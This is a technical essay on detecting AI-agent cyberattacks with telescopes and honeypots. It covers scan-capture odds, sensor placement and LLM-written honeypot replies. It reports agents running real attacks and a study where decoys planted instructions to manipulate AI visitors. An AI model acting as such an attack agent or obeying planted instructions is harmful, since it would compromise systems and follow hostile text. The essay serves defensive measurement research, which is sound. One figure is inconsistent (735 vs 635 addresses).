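# Measuring AI-driven cyberattacks with network telescopes and honeypots

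## What the sensors record and what counts as an AI-driven attack

A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that routers can reach but no machine uses, with equipment that records whatever traffic arrives there. A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, which its operator runs to record attacks on it. Nobody has an ordinary reason to contact either kind of sensor, so the traffic it receives is a mistake, a survey or an attack. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, trace honeypots back to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll laid bait for a West German hacker at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Telescope archives go back to the Code Red worm of 2001.

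For most of that time, the attacker was a person or a script. An AI agent, a language model that chooses its own actions and runs them through software tools, can now carry out attacks too, and forecasters of AI risk want to know how often that happens outside the laboratory. Counting these attacks first requires knowing which part of an attack each sensor records and setting a rule for which attacks count as AI-driven.

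### Addresses, ports and background radiation

An IPv4 address, the older and still common type of internet address, is a 32-bit number, so about 4.3 billion exist. Engineers describe a block of neighbouring addresses by how many leading bits they share. Addresses in a /16 share their first 16 bits, which leaves 16 free and gives 2^16, or 65,536, addresses. Lowering the number after the slash by one doubles the size of the block.

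The telescope at the University of California San Diego covers the unused part of a /9 and a /10. The two blocks hold about 12.6 million addresses, or one in 341 of all IPv4 addresses. (The operator's page, CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope*, gives one in 256, which is the figure for a whole /8.) It is the largest telescope available to researchers, according to *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026), which compares it with a newer /16 run by the Dutch research and education network. A program that picked addresses at random would hit the San Diego blocks about once in 341 tries and the Dutch block about once in 65,536.

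A port is a number that directs traffic to one service on a machine. By convention, port 443 is for encrypted web pages and port 22 is for remote login over SSH. A sender who tries port 443 at many addresses to find web servers is scanning.

Scans are only part of the traffic a telescope receives. CAIDA calls the whole mixture Internet Background Radiation, which also includes traffic from worms looking for new hosts, packets from misconfigured machines, and backscatter. Backscatter occurs when an attacker floods a victim with packets that carry forged return addresses. The victim tries to answer each packet as if it were a real request, and the telescope receives the replies sent to forged addresses in its range. The source of backscatter is therefore the victim of an attack, so anyone who counts sources as attackers must remove backscatter first.

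### One attack, from scan to commands

On 3 December 2025 the maintainers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The press called it React2Shell. Its formal name is CVE-2025-55182, an identifier from the CVE Program that lets people and software be sure they mean the same vulnerability. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tracked the attacks for the rest of the month in *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*.

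An attacker begins by looking for machines that respond. Most internet services use TCP, a protocol in which the two sides set up a connection before they exchange any data. The caller sends an opening packet, the SYN; the other side returns a SYN-ACK; the caller confirms with an ACK. At an unused address there is nothing to return the SYN-ACK, so an ordinary passive telescope records the SYN and nothing more. That gives the source address, the time, the port and some details of the packet's header. It does not give the purpose. In December 2025 a passive telescope could have recorded a rise in SYNs to web ports, and nothing in those packets would have tied them to React2Shell. (UDP, the other main protocol, has no such preliminaries, so a passive telescope does capture the contents of a UDP packet.)

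Many scanners work in two phases. *Spoki* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2021) describes how fast scanning tools first send hand-built SYNs without keeping any record of them, then return to the addresses that respond and open a normal connection. A passive telescope never responds, so it misses the second phase. Spoki is a reactive telescope that answers each SYN, completes the connection if the source returns, stores the first data the source sends and then closes the connection. In spring 2020, about 30% of the sources that contacted Spoki scanned in two phases. A completed connection also rules out a forged source address, because the SYN-ACK has to reach the sender.

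Singh and colleagues used two small reactive telescopes, which they call "active", with 511 and 124 addresses. The first React2Shell attack reached the larger telescope early on 5 December, Indian time, from a machine in the Netherlands that reached the smaller one about five minutes later. Over the month, the machine contacted every address on both telescopes and made 169,301 connections to the larger one. Singh and colleagues counted a connection as React2Shell only when the decoded data contained three structural traces of the exploit together. The larger telescope received attacks from 735 source addresses by that rule.

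None of those 635 addresses ran React or anything else. The senders tried the exploit on any address that accepted a connection. Researchers therefore usually count exploitation attempts, meaning traffic that tries to use a specific vulnerability, whether or not it succeeds. The number of attempts is a poor measure of how many machines were compromised.

A telescope can't record what an attacker does after getting in. The React2Shell data often contained the address of a further server, and Singh and colleagues could map those servers, but there was no machine to carry out the attackers' instructions. Recording the next stage requires a honeypot. Simple honeypots are fake passwords or documents that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. Decoys like Cowrie, a popular program that imitates an SSH server, let an operator log the passwords tried, the commands entered and the files uploaded.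 High-interaction honeypots run real or nearly real operating systems and let the intruder move around freely inside them.

| Stage | Passive telescope | Reactive telescope | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Source, time, port, packet header | The same | The same, usually at far fewer addresses |
| Connection | Opening packet only | Completed connection | Completed connection |
| Exploitation attempt | Nothing over TCP | First data sent | The exchange, as far as the decoy keeps it going |
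| Commands on the machine | Nothing | Only instructions inside the first data | Commands, uploads and their timing |

Honeypots record attacks in more detail than telescopes but give a narrower view of hostile traffic. *Merit Network Telescope* (2025), a study of two decades of telescope records, describes telescopes as the macro view and honeypots as the micro view. A honeypot's log also does not automatically show a complete attack. Hiesgen and colleagues point out that honeypots receive both phases of a two-phase scan but normally do not link them.

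Within days of disclosure, React2Shell was also on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that federal agencies must act on. The directive behind the list, *BOD 22-01*, requires reliable evidence that somebody is actively using the exploit against public or private organizations. According to SC Magazine's *CISA details Known Exploited Vulnerabilities considerations*, attempts are enough in practice, and the threat-intelligence services that CISA buys include honeypot detections. Researchers often use the catalog to evaluate their own sensors, but some of its entries may rest on other people's honeypots.

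### Three kinds of AI involvement

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in September 2026 that one can now assume every attacker uses AI in some capacity (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). On that assumption, counting any use of AI would make every attack AI-driven and leave nothing to measure. A useful definition therefore has to depend on what the AI does. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to AI in security work, distinguishes automation, augmentation and agency, and much the same division works for attackers. The test is whether fixed code, a person or a model determines the next step against the target.

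The first case is fixed code, where an attacker asks a model for a scanning script or an exploit, then runs the result like any other program. The model may have saved days of work, but it has no part in the attack once the script is running. A sensor records bytes and arrival times, which depend on the program, the network and the replies the program gets, not on who wrote it. For example, a script that calls a standard scanning tool sends that tool's packets, whoever wrote the script. There may be indirect signs of AI authorship, such as a burst of exploits that could never have worked, although people publish broken exploits too. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the vendors patched two flaws in the web language PHP on 21 October 2026, and that most were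 broken and probably AI-generated.

Heavy automation is not evidence of AI either. By 2020, around 80% of the packets at one very large telescope had a header value that ordinary operating systems rarely produce, which Hiesgen and colleagues link to scanning tools that build their own packets. The Mirai botnet controlled 400,000 hijacked devices at its peak and spread without any language model. Traffic to unused addresses was overwhelmingly automated before AI agents existed, and AI-written scripts add more automated traffic.

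In an AI-advised attack, the model helps with planning, and a human decides what to do and carries it out. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) puts this at level 2 on a scale for security tools that runs from 0 (no tools) to 5 (autonomous) and is modeled on the levels for self-driving cars. A honeypot would record the human's actions, which may be more competent because of the advice. No sensor would record the advice itself, because it passes between the attacker and the model.

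An agent reads what the target returns and chooses what to do next, without a step-by-step script for each possibility. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) divides such an attacker into the model and the harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs its commands. A defender can record the requests that reach the target and the commands that run on it. The model's messages and internal state stay on the attacker's side, so the defender has to infer from the recorded activity whether the attacker is an agent. A marker is an observable trait that serves as evidence of an agent.

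Real operations can combine human and AI work. In a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, its Claude Code agent did 80 to 90% of the work and people stepped in at critical decision points. The exploit_agent system, which Google's analysts described in November 2026, is a harder case. It compares the code of popular software before and after a patch, works out what the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and launches it. All of these steps before the launch can run on the attacker's own server, so if a single finished request reaches a reactive telescope, it may look just like a request from a script.

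We should therefore use the narrow definition, which counts an attack as AI-driven only when an agent chooses the steps. Sensors can confirm this only if the agent makes some of those choices while interacting with them, so a count of agents at a honeypot will miss those that made all their choices elsewhere. The count also excludes AI-written scripts and people advised by AI.

### Four changes that could be measured

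The claim that attacks are shifting to AI is too vague to test. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect autonomous agents to change the speed, scale, cost and operational autonomy of attacks. Sensors don't record attackers' costs, but the other three can be expressed as four quantities.

Volume is the number of exploitation attempts, sources or sessions per sensor address per day, where a session is one continuous interaction between a source and a sensor. For React2Shell, the larger telescope averaged 35,195 attack connections a day, or about 69 per address. The choice of unit matters because connections can increase without any increase in the number of attackers. A single machine in Bulgaria, for example, produced 6.7% of the traffic.

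Attack speed can be measured in two ways. Time to exploit is the interval between a stated starting event, such as the disclosure of a flaw, and the first recorded exploitation attempt. The other measure is the time between a target's reply and the attacker's next command. The two can change independently. For example, an agent could shorten the time between a patch and the first attack but take longer than a script to issue each command.

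Adaptiveness is the degree to which a source's next action depends on the target's last reply. Every machine in a conventional botnet runs the same script, so one patch or one shared signature can stop all of them. A honeypot operator could test for adaptiveness by giving similar visitors different replies and comparing what they do next. Scripts can also respond differently to different replies, but only in ways programmed in advance.

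The range of targets is the number of different products, vulnerabilities or kinds of organization that attackers try. Human attackers have limited time, so they have to choose their targets, but agents could tailor attacks to thousands of targets in parallel. The React2Shell traffic went mostly to a few web ports. A wider range would mean more attempts against software previously too obscure to be worth attacking.

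Of the four measures, only adaptiveness bears directly on whether an agent is choosing the steps. AI-written scripts could raise volume, shorten the time to exploit and widen the range of targets without changing adaptiveness. A new botnet could raise volume with no AI at all. Adaptiveness is also the hardest to measure. A passive telescope can record volume and the range of ports, but measuring adaptiveness requires a sensor that keeps replying to the attacker, which in practice means a honeypot.

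### Offensive uplift

Forecasters are usually after something further: how much more attackers achieve with AI than they would have achieved without it. This is offensive uplift. In AI evaluation the word most often means a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). "Attributable" makes it a counterfactual quantity, a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines one version of it as a ratio:

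efficacy uplift = probability that an attack succeeds with AI ÷ probability that it succeeds without AI

If AI raises an attack's chance of success from 4% to 6%, the efficacy uplift is 1.5. If attackers also launch three times as many attacks, the number of successful attacks rises by a factor of 4.5, so the efficacy uplift alone can understate the change.

Sensors record attack attempts made in a world where AI exists, but they can't show what would have happened without it. Older records can serve as the comparison only if we assume that nothing else relevant has changed since. Honeypots are also built to let intruders in, so a break-in at one doesn't count as a success against a defended target. Estimating uplift from sensor counts requires further assumptions of the same sort.

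### The position in late 2026

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out an end-to-end cyberattack in the real world. By November Google's analysts had reported one, exploit_agent, in a publication whose title states that agentic threat activity "crosses a significant threshold" (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). Their evidence came from a staging server that its operators had left exposed. The analysts also found several groups using ready-made agentic attack frameworks, such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, which for now "trade stealth for velocity" (quoted in Markovic, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026).

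## Choosing which unused addresses to watch

A sensor records an attacker only if the attacker contacts its address. A larger telescope is more likely to record attackers who pick addresses at random, and a short formula gives the exact probability. But many attackers start from a list of machines known to be running, and a telescope of any size will miss them unless its addresses are on that list.

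### The odds of catching a random scanner

The formula comes from Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*. Suppose a telescope covers a fraction p of the address space and a scanner picks each target at random, regardless of its earlier picks. Each packet then hits the telescope with probability p and misses with probability 1 − p. A scanner that sends r packets a second for T seconds sends rT packets in all, and every one of them misses with probability (1 − p)^(rT). So the chance that the telescope records at least one packet is

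P = 1 − (1 − p)^(rT)

On average, the scanner needs 1/p packets to reach a watched address, which takes 1/(rp) seconds. A /8 holds one address in 256, so a scanner sending 10 packets a second reaches it after about 26 seconds on average. A /19 holds one address in 524,288, so the average wait is about 15 hours. Actual waits vary widely. The /8 has only a 63% chance of recording the scanner within the average wait. Reaching a 95% chance takes 1.3 minutes for the /8 and 1.8 days for the /19.

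The wait matters when timing an attack, because the first recorded packet shows only the latest time the scan could have started. With the same scanner, a researcher using a /8 can be 99% sure that the scan started no more than two minutes before that packet, but with a /19 the margin grows to 2.8 days.

The formula uses r and T only as the product rT, so the result depends on the total number of packets, not on how fast they are sent. A tool that tries 200 random addresses and stops has a 0.54 chance of reaching a /8 and a 0.0004 chance of reaching a /19, however slowly it works. Researchers can no longer get data from a whole /8, because the San Diego telescope, which used to be one, has lost over a third of its addresses. The table applies the formula to existing telescopes. *Through a Smaller Lens* (Degen, Kempen and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of the San Diego telescope, the Dutch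 telescope and the telescope at Merit, an American research network.

| Telescope | Addresses watched | Average wait at 10 packets a second | Chance of recording a tool that tries 200 random addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole /8, for comparison | 16.8 million | 26 seconds | 0.54 |
| San Diego | 10.9 million | 39 seconds | 0.40 |
| Merit | 476,000 | 15 minutes | 0.02 |
| Dutch research network | 66,300 | 1.8 hours | 0.003 |
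| A /19, for comparison | 8,192 | 15 hours | 0.0004 |
| Larger React2Shell telescope | 511 | 9.7 days | 0.00002 |

Fast scanning tools can visit every IPv4 address within minutes, and a complete sweep reaches every telescope, even one with a single address. This is how Singh and colleagues recorded hundreds of React2Shell sources with just 511 addresses. A telescope's size matters most for detecting attackers who try few addresses.

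Recording one packet from such an attacker may not be enough, because stray packets are common and researchers usually require several before they call a source a scanner. A common rule, taken from the intrusion-detection program Zeek, requires a source to try 25 different addresses on one port within five minutes. The tool with 200 random targets has only an 18% chance of hitting a /8 even twice, so this rule would exclude it. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* argues that the threshold should depend on the telescope's size, and sets it at 25 addresses for San Diego, 15 for the Dutch telescope and 10 for a cloud telescope of 336 addresses. At San Diego, raising the threshold from 2 to 25 cut the number of sources classed as scanning across many hosts from 1.2 million to 47,000, although some of the others only moved to a different class of scanner. Anyone looking for slow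 attackers that send few packets has to include sources that fall below the threshold, and accept the noise that comes with them.

### What a smaller telescope loses

Large telescopes are shrinking because unused IPv4 addresses are scarce and their owners have other uses for them. Merit's telescope has lost 96% of its addresses over the past ten years. Degen and colleagues repeated a 2015 study with traffic from April 2025 to find out what researchers lose when telescopes shrink. They took seven one-hour samples, divided the telescopes into smaller and smaller blocks, and counted the source addresses that contacted each block.

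As blocks got smaller, the number of sources fell much more slowly than the number of addresses. In the Merit and Dutch telescopes, a typical /24, which has 256 addresses, received about 28.5 sources per address in an hour, or roughly 7,300 in total. A typical /16 received 1.2 per address, or roughly 79,000 in total, so 256 times as many addresses received only eleven times as many sources. Each halving of a block reduced its sources by about a quarter. A smaller telescope can also make up for its size by recording for longer. Recording traffic from a tenth of the internet's networks took five minutes at San Diego, two hours at Merit and twelve hours at the Dutch telescope.

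Small telescopes record fast scanners nearly as well as large ones do, because a fast scanner hits almost any block. But when a source sends few packets, the formula reduces to roughly p times the number of packets, so halving the telescope halves the chance of recording that source. The loss of a quarter is an average over all sources, including many that hit every block. As a telescope shrinks, tools that try only a few hundred addresses are among the first sources it misses.

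One drawback of a large telescope is that people know where it is. San Diego's blocks received traffic from at least 19.9% fewer sources per address than same-sized blocks in the other two telescopes, which suggests that some senders skip them. San Diego addresses ending in .255, a number that networks often reserve, received traffic from 4 to 11% fewer sources than others, so a researcher with only a few addresses should vary the endings.

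*How to Operate a Meta-Telescope* (Wagner, Ranadive and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to watch more unused addresses without owning them. The researchers captured unsolicited traffic to more than 350,000 unused /24 blocks in over 7,000 networks. That is about 90 million addresses, eight times as many as the San Diego telescope watches. The method needs access to an internet exchange, a site where networks hand traffic to one another, and it misses traffic that takes another route.

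### Attackers who work from a list

Moore and colleagues warned that their formula assumes scanners have no bias towards or away from the telescope. A biased scanner, they noted, makes a telescope perform like one of a different size. For an attacker who picks n targets from a list, we can keep the formula and replace p with q, the fraction of the list that consists of the telescope's addresses:

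P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Search engines such as Shodan and Censys continually scan the internet and let users look up machines by product and version. They don't list addresses that never answer, so q is zero for a passive telescope, apart from stale entries for addresses that used to be in service. If the tool with 200 targets takes them from such a search engine, its chance of touching the /8 falls from 0.54 to practically zero, and its chance of touching the /19 also falls to practically zero.

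Attackers were using these lists well before AI agents appeared. *Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) compared honeypots in several clouds with Merit's telescope and found that attackers use the search engines to find exploitable services. It also found that scanners targeting cloud machines avoided networks with no legitimate services.

The operator of an AI agent has another reason to use a list, because every target costs money in model calls and trying a dark address wastes that money. The operator could also run an ordinary scanner first and give the agent only the machines that answered. A passive telescope might then record the scanner but would never record the agent. Seeing no rise in scanning on a passive telescope is therefore very weak evidence that agents are rare.

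Getting decoys listed in a search engine can be more useful than watching millions of dark addresses. Suppose a search engine lists 50,000 machines running some product, and 100 of them are decoys. A tool that picks 200 of the listed machines at random has a 33% chance of hitting at least one decoy. The San Diego telescope, with 10.9 million addresses, has a 40% chance of recording the same tool if the tool instead picks its 200 targets at random from all addresses.

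### Renting addresses in the cloud

A sensor on a rented cloud address sits among machines that attackers want. *DSCOPE* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023) describes one such telescope. It runs on the cheapest Amazon machines in 16 regions, accepts TCP connections on every port and records what senders transmit, but never sends any data of its own. It holds each address for ten minutes and then takes a new one from Amazon's pool, so senders have no fixed block of addresses to avoid.

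In a comparison with Merit's telescope, DScope received up to 450 times as much cloud-targeted traffic as random scanning would have produced. But addresses that Amazon had acquired recently attracted 21% fewer scanners than those it had held for longer, which suggests that some attackers use outdated lists of Amazon's address ranges.

A week of DScope data cost about $70. Changing addresses often keeps the price down because the traffic to a new address levels off fast. Pauley and colleagues estimated that 72 minutes on one address captures 90% of its eventual traffic, and that keeping an address for under eight minutes gives the best value. I consider the turnover a weakness for finding AI agents. A search engine has little time in ten minutes to find an address and publish it, so a visitor working from a list of addresses was most likely looking for the previous tenant's server.

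*A Multi-Cloud View*, by contrast, kept the same addresses. Its 336 machines, spread over Amazon and four other providers, recorded incoming traffic without replying for a little over two weeks in April 2025. They received traffic from 46 sources per address per hour, compared with 1.14 for the Dutch telescope and 0.09 for the San Diego one. Scanners seen only in the cloud tended to target encrypted web pages and administration panels, while those seen only at the dark telescopes tended to target Telnet, an old remote-login service that botnets like Mirai attack.

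The choice of provider made more difference than the choice of city. Two regions of the same provider shared 35% of their combined sources on average, while two providers in the same area shared 29%. A study that rents from a single provider therefore samples the attackers who target that provider, however many countries it covers. Traffic per address also fell by about a fifth during the study, at least partly because senders gradually stopped trying to reach the addresses' earlier tenants.

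In this study, the cloud, San Diego and Dutch telescopes together found 941,000 scanners, but only 0.60% of them appeared at all three. The overlap is low partly because San Diego is tens of thousands of times larger than the cloud telescope, and 766,000 of the scanners appeared only there. The cloud telescope found about 18,400 scanners, nearly a third of which were among the 5,873 that all three recorded. Degen and colleagues, who compared equal /16 blocks and counted every source without a threshold, found that 37.0% of sources reached all three telescopes in their study within an hour. Still, 37% of the cloud telescope's scanners appeared at neither San Diego nor the Dutch telescope, so a study confined to dark space would have missed them.

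Keeping the addresses makes the data more expensive. The 336 machines cost about $79 a day at 2026 list prices. The Amazon machines cost roughly 1.1 cents per address per hour, seven times what Pauley and colleagues paid for spare machines that Amazon could take back at any time. But an address has to stay in one place and respond before anyone can list it.

### Telescopes that answer

A reactive telescope can get onto lists of responsive addresses because it answers. Ferrero, Smaragdakis and Griffioen used this in 2024 to look for attackers who scan from one set of machines and connect from another (*Revealing Informed Scanners by Colocating Reactive and Passive Telescopes*). They had a passive telescope of about 65,000 addresses, and they made a /25 (128 addresses) in the same range accept connections on every port for two and a half months.

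They then picked out the sources that had contacted the answering block but never the passive addresses. These sources probably got the block's addresses from somebody else, because a source searching for live machines by itself would probably have hit the much larger set of passive addresses too. Ferrero and colleagues call them "informed scanners".

After Ferrero and colleagues removed a flood of BitTorrent file-sharing traffic, 34,470 of 380,410 sources (9.1%) fitted the description. To estimate how many did so by chance, they applied the same test to other blocks of 128 addresses, which had stayed silent and so gave nobody anything to pass on. The share there was usually 1 to 2%, and 4.7% at most. If a cautious 5% of all sources matched by chance, around 15,500 were informed, or about 45% of the 34,470.

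Switching the answers off gave better evidence. The number of informed sources dropped immediately and settled at a tenth of its peak after about six days, whereas random scanners would have had no reason to leave.

Ferrero and colleagues also tried to match each "connector" with the "reporter" that had sent it the target. They accepted a pair only if the same single scanner had always tried the target within the hour before the connector arrived. This rule produced 192 pairs. Most connectors arrived within a minute of the report, and only 10% of the pairs used neighboring addresses. The true number of pairs must be higher, since the rule excludes operations that spread their scanning over several machines.

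Because of this split, a study of AI agents may find nothing visible linking the machine that scans to the machine that attacks. The split is not a sign of AI, though, since it was already common in spring 2024, and nearly half of the informed sources' messages were attempts to reach Windows remote desktops, a very ordinary target.

The method works best with plenty of passive space around the reactive block. Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a /20, with 4,096 addresses, does about as well as a /16. That seems optimistic to me, because they also report that the share of chance matches in the silent blocks roughly doubled each time they halved the passive telescope. At that rate, a share of 1% at a /16 would reach 16% at a /20.

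Answering also attracts irrelevant traffic. The BitTorrent flood began with about 30,000 extra sources a day, and nobody found out why. An AI agent that reaches these addresses will get no real replies, so keeping it engaged still requires a honeypot.

### IPv6, where every visitor has followed a hint

IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, has 2^128 addresses. A /32 block of IPv6 contains 2^96 of them, but that is the same fraction of the whole as a single address in IPv4. By Moore and colleagues' formula, a random scanner sending 10 packets a second would need over 13 years on average to hit the block. Scanning IPv6 at random is therefore impractical, and nearly every visitor to an IPv6 telescope must have found it through some public record. This makes IPv6 telescopes useful for learning which records scanners read.

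Bin Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, ran the largest telescope of this kind from July 2023 to April 2024. It occupied the unused part of a /32 belonging to an internet provider in southern Asia and collected 654 million packets from about 1,900 networks. The team set aside 27 smaller blocks and advertised each through a different mix of channels. The channels included announcing a route to the block, registering domain names that pointed into it, obtaining web-encryption certificates (which go into public logs), and adding addresses to the "hitlists" of live IPv6 machines that researchers publish. The rest of the /32 served as a control.

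The advertised blocks received 98.4% of the packets. Announcing a route and doing nothing else brought in about 3,900 extra packets a day. The largest increase, about 224,000 packets a day, came after a block full of honeypots received certificates. The number of networks sending packets hardly changed, so the same scanners were sending more. When Bin Tanveer and colleagues withdrew the routes to two blocks after four months, the scanning nearly stopped within hours.

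By comparison, a silent /48 in Ireland received only 300,000 packets in 16 months. An American university had a /32 with a live campus network in one half. The unused part was also silent, but it received 250 million packets in seven months.

Researchers can learn little about attacks from big totals like these. Over 90% of the packets at the main telescope were pings, which only check whether a machine is there. Two networks, Amazon's and a Chinese research network, sent about 80% of the traffic, and the Chinese one used just 46 addresses. The data also end in April 2024, too early to show much about AI agents. The technique is still useful, though. If a researcher publishes an address in only one place, such as a certificate log, a visitor to that address almost certainly found it there, directly or through somebody who reads the log. Researchers could use this to learn how an agent's operator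 finds targets. APNIC's *Unveiling IPv6 scanning dynamics* (2026) reports that IPv6 scanning grew a hundredfold at one content provider in two years, so there should be visitors to study.

### Matching the telescope to the question

| Type | Coverage | Main biases | Cost | Use for finding AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dark block | Best for random scans, including slow ones | Missing from lists of live machines; some senders avoid known blocks | Needs an owner with a great many spare addresses | Records scanning tools that an agent runs across the internet, but can't tell who or what launched them |
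| Scattered cloud addresses | Few addresses, but in ranges that attackers seek out | Differs by provider; traffic meant for earlier tenants | From about $70 a week to $79 a day | Records attackers who concentrate on the cloud, and their first message if the sensor answers |
| Reactive telescope | A few hundred addresses catch fast scanners and informed visitors | Attracts stray traffic, such as BitTorrent | A small block and some software, plus passive space for comparison | Can record an agent that arrives after another machine's scan, but only its opening move |
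| Advertised IPv6 block | Only visitors who follow public records | Mostly pings; a few networks dominate | A cooperating provider, domain names and certificates | Can show which public records lead an agent to its targets |

For a group with a modest budget that wants to find AI agents, the best choice is probably a few hundred fixed addresses that respond to connections, spread over several cloud providers. A similar set of unresponsive addresses at the same providers would show how much traffic arrives whether or not an address responds. Data from a large dark telescope would help measure random scanning, which the smaller sets sample poorly.

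The group should also look up its own addresses in the main search engines and record the date each one first appears. Until then, q is zero for any attacker who relies on those engines, unless they still list the address from an earlier tenant. A rise in visits after that date may mean only that the sensor has become easier to find.

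## Building honeypots that AI agents will engage with

A well-chosen address brings agents to the honeypot, which then has to keep them engaged long enough to show how they react to its replies. The choices that achieve this also affect who visits and how they behave, which biases any later count of agents.

### How much the decoy should do

Low-interaction honeypots imitate only the surface of a service, such as a login prompt that rejects every password. Medium-interaction honeypots also imitate some of what lies behind the prompt, as Cowrie does with a fake file system. High-interaction honeypots run real software.

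Low-interaction decoys are cheap and safe enough to run by the hundred, but they overrepresent scripts, which often continue regardless of the response. Medium-interaction decoys get longer sessions, but only until the visitor requests something they can't imitate. According to *LLMHoney* (2025), Cowrie works well against automated attacks, but its fixed replies let skilled attackers recognize it. High-interaction decoys can capture a whole attack, but they cost so much that most operators can afford only a few, too few to sample the internet well.

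More interactive honeypots don't necessarily attract more traffic. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. For 84 days they ran low-interaction honeypots, which gave fixed replies, alongside medium-interaction ones, which remembered each visitor's earlier requests and could answer simple prompts. The two types attracted similar numbers of source addresses (1,799 and 1,859), but the low-interaction honeypots received 203,303 requests and the medium-interaction ones 87,584. A few persistent sources distort these totals, including one that sent 63,690 requests to a low-interaction honeypot. The median source sent two requests to a low-interaction honeypot and three to a medium-interaction one. Median requests per source is therefore a better measure for comparing designs than total requests.

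### Replies written by a language model

A honeypot can use a language model to sustain long sessions without exposing any real software to break into. It sends the model each request, the session history and a description of the machine to imitate, then returns the model's reply. *SoK* (2025), a survey by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, traces the idea to December 2022, when McKee and Noever had ChatGPT perform ten honeypot tasks. The first working system, Shellm, used GPT-3.5 to imitate a command line, and human experts often failed to spot the simulated replies. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) lists weaknesses including slow replies and trouble giving the correct date and time.

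Human judges are less relevant if the visitors are agents. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026) used Claude Code, Gemini CLI and two simpler AI hacking agents as test attackers. The honeypots imitated 16 web applications, and one of five inexpensive models generated the replies. Each agent received a description of the application and a goal, such as deleting a database table, and could stop if it decided it was facing a honeypot. The same agents also attacked real versions of the applications and broke into between 59% and 99% of the vulnerable ones, so they were competent attackers.

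The model-written honeypots received 78.5 requests per session on average, compared with 30.7 for simple rule-based honeypots. The agents identified the rule-based honeypots most of the time but the model-written ones in only 24% of sessions. Gemini CLI detected more honeypots than the other agents, but it also misidentified real applications as honeypots nearly as often. On average, the attacker's model calls cost 3.5 times as much as the honeypot's.

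Vero and colleagues then gave the honeypots additional instructions:

| Honeypot's instructions | Requests per session | Sessions in which the agent detected it | Attacker's cost divided by honeypot's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the application | 78.5 | 24% | 3.5 |
| Also try to manipulate AI visitors with planted instructions | 49.1 | 50% | 4.6 |
| Also persuade the visitor that the application is secure | 101.9 | 45% | 3.4 |

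Planted instructions are one way to identify agents, but here they shortened sessions and made agents twice as likely to detect the decoy. An operator who puts them in every decoy will lose some of the agents the study is supposed to count.

Speed is still a problem. The five models' median reply times ranged from 3.3 to 13.7 seconds, and agents repeatedly cited delay in their logs as a reason for suspicion, although the slower models weren't clearly detected more often. A faster model cut the delay to 0.6 seconds. Reusing stored replies cut it to 0.2 seconds, but Gemini CLI then detected the honeypot in 79% of sessions instead of 50%. This may be because stored replies can contradict what the visitor did earlier, and agents often cited such contradictions.

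These results probably overstate how well the method works. Each test agent had one target and a budget of up to $10, whereas an agent working through thousands of hosts might give up much sooner. Vero and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't extend to large untargeted attacks. The test agents also date from spring 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

Model-written replies also complicate measurement because two visitors who send the same command may get different answers. If the visitors then behave differently, the honeypot may be the cause. An operator who wants to test how adaptive visitors are should use fixed replies at the points being tested and let the model write the rest.

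### Which service to imitate

The service a honeypot imitates largely determines who visits it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect an SSH server or ordinary web application to collect broad, opportunistic traffic, including any from agents. To attract more sophisticated agents, they suggest imitating industrial control systems or military networks. These decoys might record a higher proportion of agents, but that proportion wouldn't apply to the internet at large.

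The decoy also needs something worth stealing. Pasquini and colleagues build their decoys on real, working protocols and offer a reward, such as a deployment key or the password to a database. A reward that is too easy to reach can look suspicious, because valuable machines rarely have default passwords.

Decoy AI services are popular, but their results are easy to misread. The OllamaDrama decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses between 29 June and 20 September 2026. About 79% of the requests asked only for the software version or the available models. Most of the prompts were trivial tests, such as multiplying two small numbers. Some visitors attacked, trying to read private files, mine cryptocurrency or plant instructions that would make a model ask its users for bitcoin.

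*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) imitated 14 AI services on one server for eight weeks. It recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of the addresses sent only one request. Three addresses sent 601 requests carrying a program that steals cloud credentials, and a larger version of the program appeared three days after the first. InferD could also record an agent's session over many steps, but it received none.

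All of these were attacks on AI systems, but not necessarily attacks by AI systems. A script can send prompts to a language model, and an agent can attack an ordinary SSH server. Some OllamaDrama visitors asked the decoy model to read files or search the web, as an agent would, but this shows only that they wanted to use somebody else's model as an agent. One source in Russia labeled its attacks with CVE numbers, some of which were nonexistent or unrelated to the attacks. A language model may have produced the wrong numbers while writing a script, but a careless person could have made the same mistakes, and in either case the script could have run without an AI. The 290,887 requests therefore can't be used as a count of AI-driven attacks.

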